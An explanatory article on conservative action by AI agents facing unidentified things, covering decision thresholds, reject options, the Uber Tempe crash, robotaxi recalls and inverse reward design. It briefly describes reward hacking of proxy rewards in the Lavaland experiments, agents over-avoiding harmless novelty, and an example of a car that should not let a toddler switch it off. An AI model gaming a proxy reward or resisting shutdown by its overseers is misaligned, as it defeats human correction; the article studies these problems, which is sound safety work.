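# Training agents to act conservatively toward entities they cannot confidently classify

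## The choice between acting, leaving alone and asking

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a self-driving car or a language model that runs commands on somebody's computer. Sooner or later, such agents encounter things they cannot identify. This usually does no damage, but it becomes a safety problem when an action that is routine for one kind of thing would destroy or injure another.

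Suppose a robotic lawnmower finds a brown lump in long grass. The lump may be a heap of dead leaves, in which case the mower should cut through it, or it may be a sleeping hedgehog. The mower can carry on, steer round the lump, or send its owner a photograph and wait for a reply. The lump is an *unclassified entity*, meaning an object, person or system that the agent cannot identify confidently enough to know whether an action would harm it. Steering round the lump and sending the photograph are both *conservative actions*, which keep the worst plausible outcome tolerable.

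Killing the hedgehog would be *irreversible harm*, damage that no later action by the agent or anyone else can undo. A flattened flower bed does not count, because the owner can replant it even though the mower cannot. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that the idea is badly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is therefore in a sense irreversible. That would include a strip of grass left uncut on Tuesday. The definition therefore also needs a measure of how large the harm is.

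The value of asking also depends on why the agent is uncertain. The lump is already one thing or the other, and the mower merely lacks the evidence to tell which. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce, so a question about the lump may settle the matter. Asking doesn't help when the uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, such as how a fair die will land, because nobody can tell the mower the answer.

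### The decision in numbers

Let p be the chance that the lump is a hedgehog. Suppose the mower gains 1 point for cutting through leaves, loses 1,000 for killing a hedgehog, and loses 0.1 for asking a question that is always answered correctly. Leaving the lump alone scores 0. Mowing on scores (1 − p) − 1000p on average. Asking scores (1 − p) − 0.1 on average, because the mower loses 0.1 for every question and gains 1 point by mowing whenever the answer is "leaves".

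| Chance of a hedgehog | Mow on | Leave alone | Ask | Best choice | Best with nobody to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | mow | mow |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | ask | mow |
| 1% | −9.01 | 0 | 0.89 | ask | leave |
| 50% | −499.5 | 0 | 0.40 | ask | leave |
| 95% | −949.95 | 0 | −0.05 | leave | leave |

If p is the probability that a hedgehog is present, asking becomes better than mowing once the expected harm of mowing, 1000p, exceeds the penalty for asking, which happens at p = 0.0001. Asking remains better than leaving alone until p reaches 0.9, so the mower should ask whenever p is between those two values. If nobody is available to ask, it should mow only when p is below 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Having an owner within reach therefore lowers the threshold for mowing without asking about tenfold, because the mower can avoid even a small risk of harm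 by accepting the smaller penalty for asking.

If the harm has size H and asking carries a penalty of c, the agent should ask when the probability of harm is between c/H and 1 − c. With nobody to ask, it should act only when that probability is below 1/(1 + H). These formulas give a *policy*, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The policy depends heavily on H, but an agent that does not know what a thing is will often not know how bad it would be to destroy it. If the lump could be a child's hand, an H of 1,000 is far too low. The agent could plan for the worst case, but if it counts every imaginable catastrophe, it will never act. Much therefore depends on what counts as "plausible" in the definition of a conservative action, and somebody has to decide that.

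The owner's answers may also be wrong. Suppose the owner only glances at the blurred photographs and mistakes one hedgehog in a hundred for leaves. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 11p, and leaving the lump alone becomes better than asking once p exceeds about 0.08, instead of 0.9. Owners who get forty photographs a day presumably look less carefully at each, which is the main argument against an agent that asks about everything.

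### When waiting is worth something

Scoring "leave alone" at 0 treats it as final, which it often isn't. The mower can come back tomorrow, when a hedgehog will have walked off and a heap of leaves will still be there.

Economists worked out the value of such a delay for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in certain important cases, uncertainty about a project's environmental costs itself lowers the project's net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some degree. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explained the reasoning with a two-period example. In the first period, an owner can permanently develop a tract of land or keep it wild. At the start of the second, the owner learns what developed land and wild land are each worth.

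In a made-up example, developing a piece of land now earns 1 in the first period. In the second, developed land will be worth either 10 more or 10 less than wild land, with equal chances. An owner who plans on averages expects no difference in the second period, so they build now to earn the 1. An owner who expects to learn which outcome holds can wait and build only if developed land is worth more, which earns 5 on average. In general, if V is the second-period value of developing the land and leaving it wild is worth 0, the average of max(V, 0) is never smaller than max(average of V, 0). The gap between them is the value of keeping the choice open.

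Postponing a decision can benefit even an owner who does not dislike risk, but Fisher is explicit that it gains nothing without learning. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that in the original model, information arrives with time, whatever the owner decides about the land. An agent can learn this way from a hedgehog that wakes at dusk, but an unlabelled jar in a shed will look the same next week, so waiting without asking anyone about it amounts to leaving it alone.

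### What a wrong probability costs

All these thresholds take p as given, but the agent has to estimate it, so the quality of its decisions depends on its *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated mower assigns a 1% chance of being a hedgehog to each of many lumps, about one in a hundred of them is a hedgehog.

If a mower reports a probability of 0.005% when the true probability is 1%, it mows, because its estimate is below the 0.01% threshold for asking. Its expected loss is about 9 points, whereas asking would have gained it 0.89, a difference of about 9.9 points. If it instead reports 1% when the truth is 0.005%, it asks when it could have kept mowing, and gives up only 0.05 points. In this example, overconfidence loses about two hundred times as many points as an equal error toward caution.

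Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a reported one-in-ten-thousand chance of a hedgehog is not an underestimate, a tester would need about 30,000 lumps with that reported chance, none of which turned out to be a hedgehog. In a *novel situation*, one unlike anything in the agent's training, no such record exists, and the agent's learned estimates may not hold.

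### Chow's reject option, and what it leaves out

Letting a machine reject an ambiguous input is an idea nearly as old as machine reading. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, introduced it in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957; reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The machine had to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. If it could recognise c characters, it had c + 1 possible decisions, one for each character and one to reject the input as ambiguous. Chow assigned each decision a penalty, which was higher for a misreading than for a rejection. The penalty could also vary between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than taking it for a nine.

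In a second paper, from 1970, Chow summarized the rule as rejecting a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below 1 − t. If a correct reading incurs no loss, t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. For the mower, t is 0.1/1000, the same threshold of one in ten thousand. Rejected characters go to a rescan or a human inspector. Some of them would have been read correctly, and Chow found that each further cut in the error rate takes more rejections than the last.

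Researchers also call this *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act because the information is insufficient. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) use tumour diagnosis as an example of when to abstain, because a wrong diagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable one requires an expert.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a remedy. Separate thresholds may help with numerals, but they do little for a thing that belongs to no class on the list, because Chow's probabilities add up to 1 over the known characters, leaving no probability for an unknown one.

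One of Chow's examples, in which measurements of two classes follow bell curves of equal width, shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the mower's classifier has only two classes, stones and leaves, which are equally common, and separates them by a single measurement of roughness. Stones average −1 and leaves average +1, both with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A typical heap of leaves, at +1, gets odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of "leaves". A hedgehog's spines give it a measurement of 10. No heap of leaves would measure 10, but a stone is even less likely to, and the classifier only compares the two, so it reports "leaves" at odds of roughly 485 million to 1.

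Chow's rule rejects only near the midpoint between the two averages. If hitting a stone also carries a penalty of 1,000, the mower has to ask about anything with a roughness up to 4.6, which includes practically every real heap of leaves. It drives into anything rougher without asking, and hardly any of those things are leaves.

Modern neural-network classifiers have the same defect. A standard one computes a score for each class in its training data and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If one score is well above the rest, the classifier assigns that class high confidence, even when the object belongs to none of the classes. Designers can add a class called "other", but they have to supply its examples, which cover only what they thought of.

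*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the closed-world assumption, which is that every class an agent meets in use also appeared in its training. The paper discusses a robot that greets hotel guests. If a shape the robot has never seen comes into the lobby, it may be a new guest, a courier or a dog. The paper defines novelty by a thing's distance from the *nearest* known class and treats anything beyond a set distance as new. On the roughness scale, the hedgehog lies nine standard deviations from the leaves, so it would count as new under any sensible limit. A hedgehog matted with wet leaves would not count as new, because it lies only 1.5 standard deviations away.

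An agent that detects something novel must still decide what to do next. When it cannot describe the thing at all, Liu and colleagues recommend a low-risk default, such as doing nothing for the greeting robot and slowing down or stopping for a self-driving car. However, the risk of stopping depends on the road.

### From a confident label to a harmful action

An ordinary reward-maximising agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given its current estimates. The mower's classifier has no entry for hedgehogs, so its calculation gives a hedgehog zero probability. By that calculation, asking a question would reduce the reward by 0.1 and gain nothing, so the mower goes ahead without asking, with every component working as designed.

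The second gap is in the reward. A *proxy reward* is the reward function the designer wrote down, which may omit things the designer cares about. If the mower's proxy reward adds points for cut grass and subtracts points for damaged blades, killing a hedgehog does not change the score. The death is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require. A better classifier would not close this gap, because a mower that recognised the hedgehog would still have no incentive to stop.

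Current tests seldom look for such failures directly. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare agents that operate computers with agents that operate robots, and list irreversibility as one of five constraints that make physical work less forgiving. Of the 64 benchmarks they examined, five explicitly assess whether an agent anticipates the effects of its actions, and three whether it verifies the outcome.

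Researchers have tried three kinds of method. The first subtracts an *impact penalty* from the reward in proportion to how much an action changes the world or the agent's options, so the mower loses reward for flattening the lump whatever the lump is. The second uses policies that take account of several hypotheses about the world or the reward. A *robust policy*, for example, is chosen to do well even under the less favorable reward functions or world models that the agent considers plausible, so it steers round the lump as long as hitting it would be very bad under one of them. The third lets the agent ask a *mentor*, a human or trusted policy, what to do, which depends on the agent detecting that it has something to ask about.

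## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian the car kept reclassifying

Unlike the mower's classifier, the software in Uber's self-driving test cars had a category for things it could not identify. One of these cars nevertheless killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on the night of 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

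The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. But Uber had put an operator in the car because it expected experimental software to fail sometimes, and the NTSB also examined how this software failed.

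### The last six seconds

The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where the object would go. The first label below came from radar and the rest from lidar, a laser scanner.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
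| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |
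| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before the crash only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

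### How each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and treated it as new. It therefore treated Herzberg as stationary at almost every change. If a label lasted long enough for a second observation, the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane. It never predicted that she would continue walking across the road.

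A correct label might not have helped much either. Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalking, so it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Yet jaywalking was familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators for such encounters.

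Herzberg's positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision, without classifying her. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which, going by the NTSB's road measurements, began about 20 feet from the kerb. She had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace. At that speed and in the same direction, she would reach the edge of the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her there. The car was still 243 feet away at 3.9 seconds, so it had room to stop.

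### Not knowing what it was, and having no safe default

One fault was the system's failure to identify Herzberg. The NTSB treats this as a foreseeable limitation, because identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, and says Uber should have added more layers of protection to manage it.

The other fault was that the software had no safe default for an object it could not identify. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that an "other" object counted as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Uber's software thus assumed that an unidentified object would not move, which is about the most optimistic assumption available. The repeated changes of label were a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but the car did not slow down in response.

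A better classifier would have fixed the first fault in this crash, but the second would have remained when the car next met an unfamiliar object. The second fault needs a separate remedy, because a safe default has to work when classification fails.

If Uber had added a simple rule to brake for anything in the car's lane, whatever its label, the car would still have hit Herzberg, at just under 30 mph. She entered the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking and about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph. To stop in time, it had to begin braking a little over two seconds before impact, while she was still in the next lane. A useful default therefore has to cover unidentified things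 that are about to enter the car's path, which requires the software to keep a record of how they have been moving.

### Why Uber delayed the brakes

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond either of those limits. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. If the hazard remained, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if harder braking would have softened the impact.

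Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make a needless extreme manoeuvre. This concern is serious because a car that brakes sharply for every drifting plastic bag or cloud of steam is useless to passengers and endangers whoever is behind it.

Two crashes in April 2024 show the danger of unnecessary braking. In Las Vegas, a test car from the robotaxi company Zoox "braked unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another Zoox car wrongly predicted a collision with a weaving motorcycle and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox argued that neither braking problem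 was a defect, but in March 2025 it filed a recall for software it had already updated. The thresholds in the previous section therefore also depend on the harm caused by stopping for a doubtful object, which on a busy road may fall on other people.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a developmental system. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a policy of not braking to reduce the severity of a crash, which removed layers of protection.

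Judging by the speeds in the timeline, the delay alone probably made only a modest difference. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the software had started braking immediately, within Uber's limits, the car would have hit her at between 31 and 35 mph instead of 39.

The limits themselves mattered more. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Instant full braking would therefore have stopped it just short of her. But brakes take a moment to build up force, so a slow collision is more likely. The NTSB put an attentive driver's last chance to stop earlier, at about two seconds before impact.

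Volvo's simulation of the car's factory-fitted emergency braking supports the same conclusion. The system would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed when the British research centre Thatcham tested it with a crash dummy. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems.

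Uber's main safeguard during the delay was the operator, who in effect served as the car's mentor. The software gave her no signal when the delay began and sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to notice the hazard herself. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to do so, but it also cited consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. People are more likely to miss a failure when the system rarely fails. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash.

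### What Uber changed and what the board recommended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It now left Volvo's emergency braking on.

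Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that recognition improved, but weaker evidence about the default, because the software no longer faced an unclassified entity. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only for speeds up to 25 mph, where a car needs far less distance to stop.

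The NTSB made six recommendations. In two, it asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars and to evaluate those assessments. In two others, it asked Arizona to require applications for testing, with plans for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up its safety management system. None of the recommendations covers what a car should do about an object it cannot identify.

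### Unidentified obstacles in 2025 and 2026

Most object detectors in use still work from a fixed list of categories, according to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), a paper on detecting things outside such lists. Deployed systems often rely on overlapping sensors and conservative fallbacks, such as an emergency stop, rather than modelling unknown objects explicitly. For example, an undated Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a separate collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main driving software and uses both geometric algorithms and deep learning to detect imminent collisions with obstacles on the planned path. Geometric algorithms are useful here because they can detect that something is in the way without identifying it.

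Driverless cars have hit even large stationary obstacles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between its cars and chains, gates or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded, so the report doesn't separate failures to recognise a barrier from failures to stop for one. It also gives no failure rate, because it doesn't count the barriers at which the cars stopped correctly.

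A clearer case of a weak default occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", but the water was impassable. Unlike Uber's software, Waymo's detected the danger in time to respond, but on faster roads it might only slow down instead of stopping. Waymo warned that entering such water can cause a loss of control, and recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used map and weather restrictions to make the cars less likely to meet a flooded fast road, which did not require them to judge the water any better.

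Two months later, an empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It got human help only after it had entered the scene, when a remote worker guided it as it reversed out.

Caution about one hazard can also lead a car into another. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, says that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. In November, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

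## Lavaland: a robot meets terrain its designer never mentioned

Waymo could restrict where its cars drove in wet weather because it knew flooded roads were a problem, but engineers can't write such a rule for a hazard they haven't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to infer which parts of its reward function it can't rely on in a new place.

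In the Lavaland example, a designer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to cross dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a proxy reward for getting to the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot is then used somewhere that also has lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

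Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence about the *true reward*, the function that would capture what Alice wants. It limits that evidence to the world she had in mind. That world had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore can't tell from the proxy alone whether Alice would accept driving over lava or just forgot about it.

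### From one proxy to many possible rewards

The method describes a route by a list of features f, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and a reward function by a list of weights w, one for each feature. The route's reward is w·f, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

The robot first plans a route in the training world using Alice's proxy, and records the average feature counts f that result. For any candidate w for the true reward, the probability that Alice would have written this proxy is

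P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·f) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, using the feature counts each would have produced. A proxy is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour in the training world that scores well under the true reward. The number β represents Alice's skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best one.

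Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward once the robot has seen the proxy:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w beforehand.

Suppose the training world has two routes, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Alice can write only two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over the dirt. If the true reward is −1 per cell of dirt and −3 per cell of grass, the routes score −6 and −12, and with β = 1 she would write this proxy 99.8% of the time. If the true reward is −1 per cell for both terrains, the grass route is better, and she would write this proxy only 12% of the time. She is therefore about eight times as likely to write it under the first candidate reward as under the second.

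Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect any of these numbers. If the weights are independent in the prior, reading the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior, finds each route's lowest score under any of them, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest:

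chosen route = argmax over routes of (min over samples w of w·f)

Suppose the robot has drawn three samples. All three give 20 points for the target and −1 for each cell of dirt, because the training world left little doubt about those values, but each gives a different value for lava. The short route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, while the long route crosses eight cells of dirt.

| Sampled weight for lava | Short route | Long route |
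| --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | 27 | 12 |
| 0 | 17 | 12 |
| −10 | 7 | 12 |
| Average | 17 | 12 |
| Worst | 7 | 12 |

The worst-case robot takes the long route, but a robot that maximises average reward takes the short one, because the three lava weights average to zero. When rewards are linear, planning on the average over many rewards is the same as planning with one average reward, so the spread between them makes no difference.

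The robot's caution depends on the number of samples, because that affects which catastrophes it treats as plausible. If the posterior gives a 1% chance that unfamiliar terrain is disastrous, a set of 10 samples has about a 10% chance of including that possibility, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. The prior matters even more. If it allowed only positive weights, the same robot would head for the lava. The caution therefore comes from the prior, and the inference only stops an accidental feature of the proxy from overriding it.

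The robot can also take the minimum separately for each cell. This is more pessimistic because a different sample can supply the worst case at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this version substantially more robust in preliminary tests. When the robot takes the minimum over a whole route, a single sample has to contain the worst case for every terrain, and a small set of samples may not include one that does.

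### The four experiments

Lavaland is a grid on which the robot moves one cell at a time in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a robot using inverse reward design with one that followed the proxy reward literally, measuring the fraction of runs in which each touched lava.

| Condition | What the robot has to work with | Why the literal robot goes wrong |
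| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Nothing in training tested the proxy's weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | A reward fitted to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary value |
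| Classifier | A proxy based on the labels dirt, grass and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agreed during training, so a reward based on either one would have produced the same behaviour. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore prefers a target that both sensors recognise.

The raw-observation condition is closer to the problem of an unclassified entity. Each terrain has its own bell-curve distribution over the 50 numbers. Alice wants the reward to be 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. The reward has 50 weights, and the average readings for three terrains can constrain them in at most three directions. Many reward functions therefore give the same values to everything Alice showed the robot but different values to lava,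 so the robot can avoid lava cells without a concept of lava.

The robot with inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal one in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, and the raw-observation results showed essentially the same pattern. The paper plots the rates as bars without giving percentages. The scale for the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions runs only to 40%, so even the literal robot missed the lava in most runs, presumably because lava covered just 5% of the map. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing six versions under those same two conditions, which may inflate the results there and makes the raw-observation condition a fairer test.

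Every method did much worse in the classifier condition. A literal robot that labels even one lava cell as the target may drive straight to it. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to find a linear reward over the raw numbers that explained behaviour planned from labels. This result is discouraging, since Uber's software also planned from labels.

### The worst case depends on where zero is

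Adding the same amount to every route's score never changes which route has the highest average. But if the amount differs between samples, it can change which route has the best worst case, even though the ranking of routes within each sample stays the same.

In the example above, suppose the robot scores every route relative to the short one. The short route now gets 0 under all three samples, and the long route gets −15, −5 and +5. The long route's worst score is −15, so the robot drives over the lava, even though the difference between the two routes under each sample hasn't changed. In general, the robot picks whichever option the designer sets to zero unless another option scores higher under every sample.

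Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the arbitrary shifts in the samples' scores would cancel out with a perfect posterior. With a limited number of approximate samples they often don't, so the samples need a common reference point. He compares three. The first gives the robot's starting position a score of zero under every sample, so the robot tends to stay there when the samples disagree strongly. The second subtracts the score of the average behaviour from training. The third adjusts for the total reward available across all possible routes.

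The training reference worked best in Lavaland. If the training route crosses six cells of dirt to the target, it scores 14 under all three samples. Subtracting that leaves the short route with a worst score of −7 and the long route with −2, so the robot takes the long route again. Because the training route contains no lava, subtracting its score doesn't remove the samples' disagreement about lava. But Hadfield-Menell expects the best choice of reference to depend on the situation. The robot in Lavaland could usually find a route much like the ones from training, which a robot in a wholly unfamiliar place could not do.

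### What the posterior costs, and what it assumes

To calculate Z(w) exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a limited sample of proxies, and the other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, which amounts to assuming that Alice demonstrated the training behaviour β times. Both still require explicit planning, which the researchers call a bottleneck for more complex worlds. An ensemble of learned reward models can supply a range of rewards without this calculation.

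The method makes two assumptions that faster computers wouldn't fix. First, it assumes the true reward is among the candidates, or close to one of them. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for instance, probably no linear combination of the three would represent what Alice wants. Second, it assumes Alice's mistakes are independent, while real designers may keep forgetting the same kind of thing.

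The robot must also know which environment the proxy was designed for. Inverse reward design gets its caution about lava from assuming that the proxy depends on that environment, whereas *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a proxy that depends on the true reward but is otherwise independent of the environment. Assuming this dependence seems reasonable for Alice, who tested her reward on a few maps, but is harder to apply when nobody has a usable record of what the designer considered.

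### Asking about the pot of gold

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things whether or not they are harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would steer around just as it does lava. They expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

The three samples show how much asking Alice could help. The short route scores 15 points more than the long one in one sample, 5 more in another and 5 less in the third. If the samples are equally likely, a robot that always takes the short route gains 5 points on average over one that always takes the long route. A robot that asks Alice and gets a correct answer takes the short route only when it is better, which raises the average gain to 6.7. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 1.7 points.

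Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves a general version of this. If the human always chooses correctly, proposing an action and waiting for approval is never worse than acting or giving up immediately, and it is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. His example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

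*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) replaces Alice's single proxy with a series of questions in which she compares possible reward functions. Even reward functions she would never choose can reveal something about what she wants. But all the questions concern one training environment, and the paper acknowledges that the method can't infer the weight of a feature missing from that environment, such as lava.

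Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, moved the questions to the environments an agent meets in use. The agent stores these environments until it has a batch, then chooses the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. For each environment in the batch, the designer picks the reward function that produces the best behaviour there. The agent updates its posterior after each answer and carries it into the next batch. Until it has learned enough, it plans cautiously, either using the worst sampled reward or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the samples.

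Liampas tested this on grids of 12 by 12 cells. With all features present from the start, the agent found the true reward after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. The 2018 method came close after about 50 updates but never fully recovered the true reward. In another experiment, each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones, and the agent needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance. Each update used one answer, so the designer would have had to answer about 40 questions.

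That is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use in two ways. The agent had a slot for every new feature before it appeared, much as the robot in Lavaland's easier conditions had an indicator for lava. The answers also came from a program that knew the true reward function, which a human designer doesn't have. Liampas notes that people would find it very difficult to judge a reward function from its weights, and suggests showing them the resulting routes instead.

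The agent also has to survive its first encounter with lava, because it asks only after completing a batch. Until then, its only protection is cautious planning, which still had the pot-of-gold problem. Liampas observed what he calls "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. He warns that an agent penalized very heavily for uncertainty could choose an action it knows is harmful over a good one with an uncertain reward.

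A designer can answer some questions before the agent starts its task. In a method from DeepMind (2019), a model generates hypothetical behaviour and a user gives feedback on it. The system learns from this feedback to predict rewards and unsafe states before an agent attempts the task, so the agent doesn't have to visit a dangerous state to learn about it. However, the model learns from data such as random movements or safe demonstrations, and if those contain no lava, it will presumably seldom generate any.

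*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a more recent successor, keeps the worst-case approach without the questions. It trains a policy against the set of proxy rewards that correlate sufficiently with the true reward, which protects against a broader range of mistakes than training on one fixed proxy. But if the data used to measure the correlation contain no lava, the set can include rewards that give lava any value. A policy trained for the worst of them then has the same reason to avoid new terrain, even when it is harmless.

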